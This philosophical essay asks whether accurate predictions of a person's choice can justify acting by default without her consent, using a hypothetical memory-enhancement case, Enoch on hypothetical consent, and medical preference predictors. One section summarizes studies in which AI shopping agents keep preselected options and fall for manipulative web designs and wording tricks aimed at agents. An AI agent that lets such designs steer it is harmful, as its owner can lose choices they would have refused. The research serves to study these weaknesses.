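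If people's reactions are not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Perdomo imagines an outcome that is one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely than announced if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, because the outcome's probability is always one point away from the forecast. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and a number just above it will be right on average. Perdomo proves that by watching people's reactions and randomizing when necessary, a forecaster can always find a method that is right on average, however abruptly people react. The papers of 1954 had shown that correct forecasts exist when reactions are continuous, but not how to find them efficiently.

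Being right on average may not be worth much. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster who stays near 50 percent predicts each outcome no better than a coin toss. If the forecaster announced 100 percent instead, the outcome would become 99 percent likely, so the forecast would rarely be wrong. Announcing 0 percent would work equally well. Forecasters here are most accurate when they steer people firmly in one direction, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either direction.

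The same thing could happen to Mara. Suppose she trusts the system's knowledge of her, so that she will accept with probability 0.95 if she hears that she will probably accept, and with probability 0.2 if she hears that she will probably refuse. Either probability would then be correct if the system announced it. A perfect record of public forecasts would therefore not show that the system had left people's choices alone, because it could have influenced them by selecting which correct forecast to announce.

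Keeping the forecast secret does not fully avoid the problem, because the default can reveal it. If Mara knows that the provider sets each person's default to the option they are predicted to choose, she can infer the prediction from her default. Unlike a probability, the default has to be one option or the other, so it amounts to a definite prediction. A contrarian would opt out of either default. But few customers are contrarians, and people tend to read a default as a recommendation, so the forecast behind it will probably make most of them more likely to accept it.

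### When a person's AI agent answers

AI agents may increasingly read letters about defaults on people's behalf. These programs use a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as shopping or dealing with forms. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents often opt out less reliably than their owners, even though they do not get tired or put things off.

In the basket game, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default essentially every time, compared with 88 percent for people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. Most of the models often accepted the default even when another basket was better. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), the later journal version, adds that newer reasoning models can come closer to human levels, but only in some configurations and with a lot of computation.

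Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents, built on six models, to a simulated online grocery, where each agent chose between two products in six categories. By design, the agents chose the target product about half the time when nothing was preselected. When the shop preselected it, agents with reasoning switched off kept it 92 percent of the time, and agents set to reason at length kept it 86 percent of the time. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. With extensive reasoning, the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 84 to 48 percent, so the default no longer had an effect. But reasoning made agents slightly more likely to follow a label about other customers' satisfaction.

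These agents had been told to pick whatever they preferred and had no information about their owner's tastes. Keeping a preselected brand of pasta is reasonable if nobody has expressed a preference, so the results do not show that agents would override a clear instruction.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) ran a harder test by inserting manipulative designs into 55 real shopping and service websites. Some of these designs preselected an option that benefited the company, such as a protection plan. Twenty-nine people avoided the preselected options 44 percent of the time, and five agents avoided them between 13 and 37 percent of the time. The differences between people and agents were not statistically significant, but there was no evidence that the agents did better. One agent, from OpenAI, often stopped to ask for confirmation, and the researchers' automated reply told it to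 go ahead, although a real owner might have refused.

Agents also struggle when a company makes it hard to leave. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents against manipulative designs. Obstruction was the most effective kind, succeeding on average 89 or 97 percent of the time, depending on how the agents were built. Without the manipulative designs, leading agents completed more than 99 percent of the same tasks.

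Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models decide how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a pool shared by four players. In some versions, the form already contained the number 26, which no sensible strategy would lead to. Every version stated that the model could choose a different number. GPT-5.4 chose 26 with probability 0.27 when the form described it as pre-selected, and 0.88 when the form described it as pre-filled and said the model could keep it or choose another. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probability was 0.90 with that second wording and zero when the form included the words "select whatever number you prefer." GPT-5.1 chose 26 at least 92 percent of the time under every wording.

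For Mara, this means that a sentence telling her she may opt out could satisfy a regulator and still have little effect on her agent. The provider writes the sentence and can test different versions on the common models, and a person who checked the letter for fairness might find nothing wrong with it. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudges" for changes that influence AI agents while leaving the choice much the same for humans, and they looked for signs of them in more than six million product listings on Etsy.

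With the losses assumed earlier, enhancing Mara by default was better than asking her only if fewer than about 19 percent of unwilling people failed to object. The agents in *SusBench* kept preselected options between 63 and 87 percent of the time. If Mara's agent handled the clinic's letter the same way, the default would be far worse than asking. An agent would probably be more careful with brain surgery than with a protection plan, and its designers could have it pass every medical question to its owner. But the provider would have to test this for many different agents. Agents' failures would also be less scattered than people's, because if one popular model misreads the letter, everyone who relies on it misses the chance to object.

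Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites label preselected options so that agents can recognize and discount them, that developers publish how strongly each model responds to defaults, and that agents check important actions against their owner's stated criteria before taking them. The last safeguard works only if the owner has stated some criteria, and Mara may never have told her agent anything about memory enhancement.

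Active choice has a similar weakness. If the provider asks Mara a question and her agent replies, the reply is another prediction of what she would choose, made by a system acting for her. It may be a better prediction than the provider's. But if the provider records it as Mara's own answer, it will go into the data that train the next model, along with any tendency the agent has to say yes. Even the random sample would stop working as a check unless the provider made sure that the people in it answered for themselves.

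## Whether "you would have chosen it" counts as consent

Suppose the provider enhances Mara although she hasn't answered its letter, and she complains. The provider replies, correctly, that she would have said yes if she had answered. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which is consent a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Such appeals are common. Doctors, for example, can justify giving an unconscious stranger a blood transfusion by saying that the person would have agreed if awake. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) asks how consent that nobody gave could justify anything.

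### Two objections to hypothetical consent

Consent changes what other people may do. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* gives the example of someone who is desperate to reach the airport and asks to borrow your car. If you agree, you waive your right that they not take it. Taking it might still be wrong, for instance if your family needs the car and the trip is unimportant, but it would no longer violate your right. Philosophers call this ability to change rights and duties a normative power.

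Consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it. If you would have lent your car but nobody asked, you haven't waived any right over it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person, and to someone demanding a medal because they would have won under other conditions. On this view, hypothetical consent is not even a weak form of consent.

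The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work even when the treatment is justified. The unconscious patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live and cares about people and projects. Those are already reasons to give it to her. Enoch calls the precise version the Transitivity Argument. For the transfusion, it runs:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
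2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. "Because" is transitive: if A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify the transfusion.

If this argument is sound, the provider cannot defend itself by citing the forecast of Mara's choice. It would have to argue directly that a better memory is good for her, and would then be acting on its own opinion of her interests.

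Denying that she has underlying reasons is unpromising. People ask what a patient would say if awake or well informed because she would then respond better to reasons. A more modest answer is that hypothetical consent is only evidence. For example, someone who asks what Jesus would do may treat the answer as evidence of what is right without thinking that Jesus's doing it makes it right. Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can be evidence, but thinks it is sometimes more than that.

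### The Christian Scientist and the Anxious Patient

Enoch is willing to grant the argument up to its fourth line but rejects the move to the fifth. He points out that several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect would occur with any of them, solubility explains it better than the particular structure present. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion from fear of death, love of life, blind trust in doctors or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her whichever of these is her reason, what matters is that she would agree.

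This works well when the imagined condition is "if she were awake" or "if she knew the facts," but less well when it is "if she were rational," because asking what a rational person would accept may already mean asking which reasons are good. A forecast of what Mara would say today relies on her own reasons, while a forecast of what she would say if she were perfectly rational could include much of the forecaster's own opinion.

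This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it sometimes does, Enoch compares two patients who need a transfusion to survive. The Christian Scientist rejects transfusions because of her religion, and the Anxious Patient rejects them because he is afraid of needles. In one version of each case, the patient is conscious and refuses. In the other, the patient is unconscious but would have refused if awake. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the unconscious Anxious Patient. He is unsure about the other three cases, but he is confident that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the Anxious Patient, whether or not the patients are conscious.

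Several simple explanations of the difference fail. Both unconscious patients would have refused, so their hypothetical answers are the same. We can also stipulate that neither would refuse if fully rational. Treating the Christian Scientist still seems worse even if we suppose that she would be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterward.

Enoch's explanation is that her refusal reflects a deeper commitment. She identifies with it and wants to be someone who refuses, whereas the Anxious Patient may see his fear as an affliction and wish to be rid of it. Treating her against her faith is an assault on her self, in a way that treating him is not. Hypothetical consent therefore matters when the imagined conditions reveal a person's deep commitments and exclude desires the person disowns.

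But then the deep commitments may be all that matters, and hypothetical consent may add nothing. To test this, Enoch imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as anyone but would give in and ask for the transfusion when facing death. If he is awake and asks, Enoch thinks doctors should give it to him, though the good of staying alive may be part of the reason. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favor, and Enoch has no clear verdict. This patient seems to him different from both the steadfast believer and someone without the faith, so he infers that commitments and hypothetical consent each carry some weight.

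That is weak support, since it rests on a case he finds unclear. The contrast with the waking man is more instructive, because once he asks for the transfusion, doctors don't have to decide whether his faith or his wish to live is more truly his own. They do have to decide this for the unconscious man, and even a perfect prediction of what he would say doesn't answer the question.

### The salt and the borrowed book

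So far the concern has been non-alienation, or living by one's own deep commitments. Enoch distinguishes it from sovereignty, or having the last say over a matter that is one's own. His daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she infringes his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments involves salt.

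The two concerns can conflict. Enoch (2020) explains in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that interfering with a weak-willed person may bring that person's life closer to their own commitments and still violate their sovereignty.

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can address the concern for non-alienation, because a treatment can fit someone's commitments whether or not they have agreed to it. But it can never address the concern for sovereignty. If the salt is a person's own decision, what he would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant. Enoch's political example is a government that acts in harmony with everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say, which is still a dictatorship. A superintelligent system that gave everyone what they would have chosen, without letting them choose, would be a dictatorship too.

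Sovereignty leaves a little room for interpretation. An editor who corrects an obvious slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty as well as her commitments. But if she insists that it isn't a slip, the editor can no longer claim to respect her sovereignty by correcting it, even if the correction serves the music she cares about.

A system can also correctly predict the answer to the wrong question. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it unasked. A system could predict perfectly whether the colleague would agree if asked and still be wrong about whether you may take the book without asking. Mara might likewise accept the enhancement if the provider asked her, but be furious to receive it without having answered.

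For such cases, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want for the actual person in her actual situation. The colleague's adviser would presumably say to leave the book alone. The provider could therefore instead predict whether Mara would mind being enhanced without being asked. But even a correct prediction that she wouldn't mind would replace one piece of hypothetical consent with another, because she would not actually have agreed to that arrangement either.

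### How the medical debate divides

Preference predictors have made this a practical dispute in medicine. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares them with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99 percent of the city's blue buses and a rival runs the rest, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus was the rival's. Given all the evidence, the bus still more likely belonged to the larger company, but the great majority of American courts would not hold that company liable on the statistic alone.

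Sharadin then imagines a hospital that disregards a patient's written refusal of palliative care because people with the same characteristics are 99.94 percent likely to want it. Nobody proposes doing this, but the patient's complaint is surprisingly hard to state. People can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the statistics are strong enough, following them is more likely to give the patient what they want than following the document.

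One explanation of the complaint is that the hospital treats the patient's preferences as a product of group membership, even though the patient formed them for reasons. Sharadin leans toward the view that there is no real problem. For example, a dinner guest who learns that public radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale may bring wine to a host who listens to public radio. The host may feel insulted on hearing why, but the guest can explain that the correlation was only a way to find something she would like, and that using it didn't mean denying that she had formed her own taste.

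This is a good defense of making predictions, but it doesn't show that a correct prediction gives anyone permission. The guest needs no consent to bring wine, but a guest who correctly predicts that the host would lend out her car still has to ask for it. The distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation also lets us state the complaint that was hard to state before, which is that the hospital overrode a decision the patient had made. Better statistics don't excuse that. Sharadin regards caring about the directive for its own sake as a kind of fetish, but a patient can want their decisions to govern their treatment without caring about the document itself.

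Others disagree about whether the method of prediction matters. Earp and colleagues described one standard in their 2024 proposal, under which a prediction need only match the choice the patient would make. Critics reply that the method matters too, and that a predictor should use only information the patient would accept as relevant. A devout patient, for example, might want relatives to consider her religion but not her age. Defenders answer that the predictor uses her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for the treatment. They add that while a patient is unconscious, she cannot run her own life, so others can only try to make its course fit her values, which they can do better with a more accurate prediction.

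Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds a defense against such autonomy-based objections convincing but raises another objection. Someone might want a particular treatment and still not want an algorithm to work that out. This resembles the colleague's attitude to the book, though most people don't seem to share it. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent would not. The survey asked about a time when they could not speak for themselves, so the majority's answer doesn't show what people want while they can.

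Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that a predictor can't serve the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide. On this view, respecting autonomy concerns people's own decisions and isn't the same as giving them the right treatment. Predictors may still be worth building because they honor a patient's unique identity or relieve relatives of a burden. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reconstruct the argument behind Annoni's view. If matching a patient's presumed values were enough to respect autonomy, it would be enough for competent patients too. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that the patient would prefer it, and still count as respecting the patient's autonomy.

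Earp and colleagues reply that respect comes in degrees and takes different forms depending on the circumstances. While a patient can decide, the patient's own choice has clear priority, and a secret placebo undermines it even if the placebo fits the patient's values well. When the patient can't decide, doctors should look first to any advance directive and only then to the patient's wider values. They also argue that Annoni's standard is too strict, because doctors renew prescriptions and treat unconscious patients in emergencies without getting explicit consent each time, and few bioethicists think this violates autonomy.

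The two sides are partly using the same word to mean different things. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, makes a similar point. Its discussion suggests that doctors who think of autonomy as sovereignty will see prediction as futile, while those who think of it as authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences, will see it as helpful. It adds that doctors who hold the sovereignty view should find decisions by relatives equally futile. So for an unconscious patient, the dispute is mainly about what to call a practice that most of the participants would permit.

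### Mara can answer

The case for predictors in medicine rests on necessity, since somebody has to decide, nobody can ask the patient, and some guesses are better than others. Mara's provider faces no such necessity, because it can ask her and she comes to no harm while it waits. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* treats adults who can decide for themselves as the straightforward case, in which doctors should be guided by the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues also put direct choice first, so their defense of predictors does not support Mara's provider. Her situation is closer to that of the competent patient in the placebo example, except that the provider has told her what it plans.

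In an example from Enoch, you are about to step onto an unstable bridge, and I have no language in which to warn you, so I hold you back until an interpreter arrives. I can plausibly say that you would agree if you knew about the bridge. Because you are conscious, the example may seem to help the provider, but you can still decide once the interpreter has explained, whereas enhancing Mara would take away her choice. The equivalent of holding her back is to leave her memory alone until she answers.

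Mara, who is ashamed of her dread of operations, most resembles the conscious Anxious Patient. Enoch is unsure whether doctors may override even that patient's refusal, though the patient needs the transfusion to survive and Mara doesn't need a better memory to survive. If the enhancement fits her commitments, that would answer the concern for non-alienation, but the concern for sovereignty would remain.

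A prediction can become part of a real decision. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could fill in an advance directive, which the person would then approve or edit while still able to. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* likewise distinguishes a reconstruction of what a patient probably wants from a preference that the patient has thought about and authorized for later use. If Mara had signed an instruction to follow the system's forecasts whenever she failed to reply, that would be actual consent, although one might doubt that a general instruction covers a permanent change to her brain.

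### Whether an opt-out leaves her the last say

The provider can say that it used the forecast only to choose a default and never treated it as consent. The final decision was hers, since she could have stopped the operation with one word. This is a better defense than saying that she would have agreed.

This is often a good defense. If the daughter announces that she will keep the salt at her end of the table unless her father asks for it, and passes it as soon as he does, he has little to complain about. Enoch himself allows that the absence of an objection may be enough for a blood transfusion, in suitable conditions, though not for sex. And many defaults don't need consent. An airline has to seat each passenger somewhere, and nobody has a right to be left without a seat until they choose one. If the airline guesses well and lets people move, it doesn't have to claim that they consented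 to their seats.

Mara, however, has a right that nobody operate on her brain, and she keeps it until she waives it. Leaving her alone requires no permission, so a default of no enhancement does not depend on any claim about what she would choose. The two defaults are therefore not equivalent, even though both take effect while she is silent.

Suppose a neighbor leaves a note saying he will take your car on Friday unless you object. You can easily stop him, but you now have to read your mail and reply to keep a right you already had. If an unanswered note gave permission, anyone could get permission by sending enough notes, most easily from people who are slow to answer.

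Enoch distinguishes how a person's consent affects what others are permitted to do to her from how it affects what they are likely to do. Losing either effect would seriously reduce her autonomy. A real opt-out protects Mara's control over what happens, because she can prevent the operation. Whether it also respects her power to decide what is permissible depends on whether she used that power by staying silent.

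### What her silence means

Renzo notes that philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. Some think consent is a state of mind, such as an intention to allow something, while others think it requires an act that communicates this to someone else. Silence can meet both standards. When the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to finishing early, and pauses, the people who say nothing have agreed, because they heard the question, know that silence counts as a yes, and could easily speak up. People who are sent a letter about a default may not have read it, may not know that silence counts as a yes, and may find it hard to object.

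Mara may never have noticed the notice, perhaps because it went to an old address or her AI agent filed it with the advertisements. In that case she has neither formed nor communicated an intention, so her silence is not consent on either view, and an opt-out she didn't know about gave her no say. The provider has only its forecast of what she would choose, so it is relying on hypothetical consent, and it would be even if the forecast were perfectly accurate.

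She may instead have read the letter, understood it, meant to think about it at the weekend, and then done nothing. This case is harder to judge. She had a fair chance to object, and adults often have to live with the results of missing a deadline. An employee who ignores a clear letter about a pension can't reasonably complain that the employer offered no choice. But missing a deadline is different from giving permission, just as carelessly leaving a car unlocked doesn't give anyone the right to take it.

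If consent is a state of mind, the Mara who put off her decision has not consented. If it is an act of communication, the provider could argue that she knew it would count her silence as consent. But the provider made up that rule, and she never agreed to it. People at a meeting share an understanding of what silence means, whereas Mara only received a letter stating what hers would mean. And if dread kept her from replying, the provider would be treating her silence as consent even though it came from her main reason to refuse.

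Finally, she may have read the letter, wanted the enhancement, and not replied because she knew the default would give it to her. This is actual consent, because she intended to allow the operation and used the signal the provider had offered her. The forecast adds nothing to the justification here, and her consent would be just as real if the system had predicted a refusal. It could still be flawed, as any consent can be. Enoch points out that people sometimes agree because their circumstances leave them few good options, and Mara may feel that she has to keep up with her enhanced colleagues, but the same doubt would apply to a spoken yes.

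The provider can't tell these silences apart. Suppose 100 people like Mara let the date pass: 30 never saw the letter, 50 put it off, and 20 knowingly let the default stand. Even if the system is right that 95 of them would have said yes if asked, only 20 have clearly consented, and no test of the system's accuracy would reveal that number.

A more capable system might identify those 20. It might, for instance, have a record of Mara telling a friend she was happy to let the date arrive. Its forecast would then be evidence of consent she had actually given, like testimony from a witness who heard her agree. This is a legitimate use of prediction, and it might be enough for a hotel booking. For a permanent change to her brain, the provider would still have to explain why it inferred her state of mind instead of asking her.

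With ordinary surgery, Mara would have to come to the clinic, and the surgeon could ask her there. The default would in effect have booked her an appointment, which is a much smaller thing to do without her consent. If the enhancement required no visit, such as an update to an implant she already had, the provider could change her memory based on the forecast alone, without her having done anything.

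## What a person's own decision adds to a correct prediction

The provider needs Mara's consent however accurate its forecast is. But deciding might also matter to Mara, even if the system never makes a mistake. She may think a choice is less free if somebody can foresee it. Or she may think her choice is free, but that the provider takes something from her by acting on the forecast before she decides. These worries are separate, since a system could predict everything Mara does without ever acting on its predictions.

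### Whether a predictable choice can be free

Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. On this view, freedom depends on how a choice comes about. If Mara thinks about her reasons and chooses because of them, her choice is free, even though someone who knows those reasons well may be able to predict it. Similarly, a friend who knows that a man has been a vegetarian for thirty years can predict that he won't order the steak, but the man still chooses his meal freely.

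Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether ordinary people think someone can have free will if their decisions can be predicted perfectly. In three experiments, participants read about future scientists or mind readers who could predict every decision perfectly. Most participants still thought the people in the stories had free will, unless the predictors could also manipulate them.

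*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, reports a similar study of 122 students. In the story, a woman called Jill wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict each of her decisions before she is aware of making it, but they can't alter her brain activity. They predict that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too. Ninety-one percent of the students agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90 percent agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 percent agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed.

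These students may not have fully accepted the story. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (2017), Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols gave the 2014 scenarios to 102 people and asked further questions. Of those who read that the scientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94 percent said she chose freely. But 69 percent of those who said this also thought she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote. Rose and colleagues conclude that people misread the story because they believe in free will. They take Jill to be free, so they imagine that she could still depart from the prediction.

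That is probably true of some participants. In an earlier study's scenario, a supercomputer predicted a bank robbery 20 years before the robber's birth. According to the 2024 survey *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, some people in the pilot said that such a prediction was impossible because the robber must have free will. But "could have voted for someone else" is ambiguous. A compatibilist can say that Jill could have done so, meaning that nothing would have stopped her if she had wanted to, and still accept that the scientists knew she wouldn't want to. Rose and colleagues' question does not distinguish participants who read the phrase this way from those who misunderstood the scenario.

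A survey can't settle whether perfect prediction is compatible with freedom, but participants had much clearer views on manipulation. Everyone in Rose and colleagues' first experiment denied that Jill chose freely when the scientists in the story made her vote for a different candidate. The scientists who leave Jill free only watch her, whereas Mara's provider intends to act on its prediction.

### Véliz's case for defying forecasts

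Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a much darker view of prediction in her 2026 book *Prophecy*. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she writes that predictions are never facts, because the future doesn't exist yet. When forecasts about people become more accurate, she argues, it is because somebody is determining what they will do. If you put a man in jail, for example, you can easily predict where he will be tomorrow. She advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance." Before their 1971 boxing match, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest, but Frazier fought harder than ever and won.

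In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation about the book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a job applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. Nobody hires the applicant because other employers use similar algorithms, so the company that made the forecast can call it accurate. Véliz says predicting an individual's future in this way amounts to passing a sentence. She accepts forecasts about populations, for public health or supply chains, but thinks nobody should use forecasts about individuals to give or refuse them opportunities.

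Parts of this are hard to accept. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book in The Philosopher, objects that some statements about the future already seem true, such as that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. Mara's provider also claims only that she will probably accept, so it doesn't need her acceptance to be a fact yet. And accuracy doesn't always come from control, since neither the vegetarian's friend nor Jill's scientists control anything. Véliz is right about forecasts that help bring about what they predict, as some defaults do, but this doesn't show that predictability alone makes a choice unfree.

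Her argument is stronger as an objection to treating a forecast as settled. Jill can try to defy the scientists, and although they foresee her attempts, her vote doesn't count until she casts it. The job applicant can't try to defy the forecast, because the employers act on it first. If the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out. Unlike the applicant, Mara can object, but only if she knows about the default and replies in time.

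Suppose election officials trusted the scanner so much that they recorded Jill's votes in the morning and told her to stay at home. The forecast would be correct and the totals the same, but Jill would not have voted. Doerfler reports in *Affording Choice*, a review of the book *Choosing Not to Choose*, that Sunstein himself would not register people's votes for their usual party by default, because voting is supposed to be an active choice. Something is missing when officials vote for Jill, even if they make no mistake. Whether the same thing is missing in Mara's case depends on what deciding would have done for her.

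### Preferences that do not exist until someone decides

Sometimes a decision creates the preference that it expresses. Raskoff's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* starts from what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and a philosopher may prefer each career in some respects but have no settled view about how much those respects matter. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one career would decide the matter, so if she is still torn after the raise, her preferences are incomplete.

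The provider could try this test on Mara. If she were undecided and stayed undecided when offered a small discount, her preferences between her present memory and a better one would be incomplete too. Raskoff finds the same kind of difficulty in medical decisions such as whether to get a cochlear implant late in life.

People exercise what Raskoff calls formative autonomy when they settle such a question by deciding what matters more to them. A nudge can interfere with this in two ways. The person may drift into a legal career, for example, because it was the easiest path, and never settle whether she wanted it. Or she may adapt, and come to prefer the law only because she is now a lawyer. Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably worse, because whoever nudged her has then given her a preference she had no part in forming.

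A forecast can be correct before the person has formed the preference it predicts. Nahmias, in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, imagines someone who has to choose between two job offers by five o'clock and has several hours left to think. He says there is not yet an answer to what this person will decide. A perfect predictor might give one at noon, but only by working out where the afternoon's thinking would lead. If it then accepted the job on the person's behalf, that thinking might never take place, and the person might never form the preference that the forecast relied on. Similarly, the system might be right that Mara would come to want the enhancement if she had to answer. If the provider operates first, she gets the enhancement without having come to want it.

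She might still make up her mind afterward, since people often come to identify with things they never chose, such as their native language, but by then one of the two options would be gone. This matters much less when the default is reversible, and hardly at all for something as minor as an airline seat.

Asking Mara doesn't guarantee that she will settle anything either, since she may tick a box to get rid of the form. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, counts even an answer that resembles a coin toss as active choosing. Raskoff admits to not knowing how anyone rationally settles incomplete preferences. If formative autonomy is the reason to let Mara decide, she needs time and a chance to talk the decision over, in addition to being asked.

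### Scanlon's three reasons for wanting a choice

Some choices are not hard in Raskoff's sense, but people with clear preferences may still want to make them themselves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes instrumental, representative and symbolic reasons for wanting to choose in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

The instrumental reason for letting people choose is that it makes them more likely to get what they will like. A diner usually wants a menu because she knows her own tastes better than the cook does. This reason depends on her predicting her own satisfaction better than others can, so an accurate enough system would remove it.

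A choice has representative value when people want the result to express their own taste, judgment or feelings. One of Scanlon's examples is an anniversary present. Suppose a shop predicts exactly which necklace a man would choose for his wife and delivers it before he has thought about it. She gets the same necklace, but it no longer shows that he thought about her. Better prediction doesn't help, because the choice has to come from him.

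Mara might have a reason of this kind. She is ashamed of her dread of operations, and she has taken risks for her languages before. Saying yes despite the dread would be brave, and she might value having done that almost as much as the better memory. If the provider operates because she didn't reply, she gets the memory without having faced the decision. Someone who only wanted a better memory would lose much less from this.

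The symbolic reason for letting people decide is that, where adults normally make a decision for themselves, taking it away from one of them suggests that she is not competent to make it. Airlines can assign seats without insulting anyone because they do it to everyone. But a clinic that asked its other patients and not Mara would be treating her as a lesser adult, and she might still feel insulted if it explained that she was easier to predict. If such defaults became common, the insult might fade, so this reason is less secure than the representative one.

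Scanlon also connects choice with responsibility. He imagines officials who have to move hazardous waste and who warn residents to stay away. A resident who hears the warning and goes to look anyway has a weaker complaint if he is harmed than one who was never told, because he had a good opportunity to avoid the danger. Mara's provider could make the same argument if it had warned her clearly. But the officials had to move the waste, whereas nobody has to operate on Mara, so the provider has much less excuse for making her protect herself.

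People may also want to avoid responsibility. Doerfler observes that drivers stuck in traffic feel worse if they rejected the route their navigation system proposed. If Mara accepted the operation and regretted it, she would have herself to blame, and a default might spare her some of that. But it would also make it harder for her to regard a good result as her own doing, so she might value it less. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, cite several studies in which people valued things they had picked more than identical things that others had picked for them. If the same holds for an enhancement, giving Mara what she would have chosen is not quite as good for her as letting her choose it.

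### Practice in judging

Deciding is also a skill that people may lose if they stop using it. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) warns that people who refuse help from AI may be so overwhelmed by the number and difficulty of their choices that they lose agency, the ability to pursue their aims effectively. If they accept the help, they may lose autonomy, because the priorities that govern their lives come less and less from themselves. Koralus calls this second danger "autocomplete for life" and proposes AI systems that ask people Socratic questions and leave the judgment to them.

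Daus (2025) makes a related argument about medicine in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*. Daus argues that autonomy includes working out which of one's preferences matter most, and that thinking about death encourages people to do this. A system that accurately predicted patients' wishes could relieve them and their relatives of that thinking, and so somewhat weaken their integrity.

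Practice is a good reason for people to make some decisions themselves, but it is rarely a reason they must make a particular one. Any loss of judgment would come from thousands of defaults together, not from a machine choosing one pension fund, so an architect who evaluates each default separately would never count it. Mara will probably make this decision only once, so she will not get better at it, but she might learn something about her priorities that helps her with other decisions.

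Doerfler doubts that active choice teaches people as much as its defenders assume. Someone choosing among thousands of films tends to fall back on a familiar kind, whereas a default could deliberately include unfamiliar ones. This is a fair point about films but less persuasive about judgment, because watching an unfamiliar film that an algorithm picked may broaden someone's taste without giving them practice in choosing.

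### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control apart from the results it brings. This is difficult, since people may keep control only because they expect to do better with it.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a game in which a principal could keep a decision right or pass it to an agent. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into making it succeed. The principal had to state the minimum effort they would require from the agent in order to delegate. At that level, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive to the principal. Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds, so the researchers later offered principals the same lotteries with no decision attached and measured each one's cash value to them. The delegation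 lottery was worth about 17 percent more on average, so principals had demanded extra money to give up control. The large majority of participants valued the decision right for its own sake.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each of them was to succeed, so the researchers could separate a wish for control from overconfidence. Based on these estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but the participants did so 64.9 percent of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

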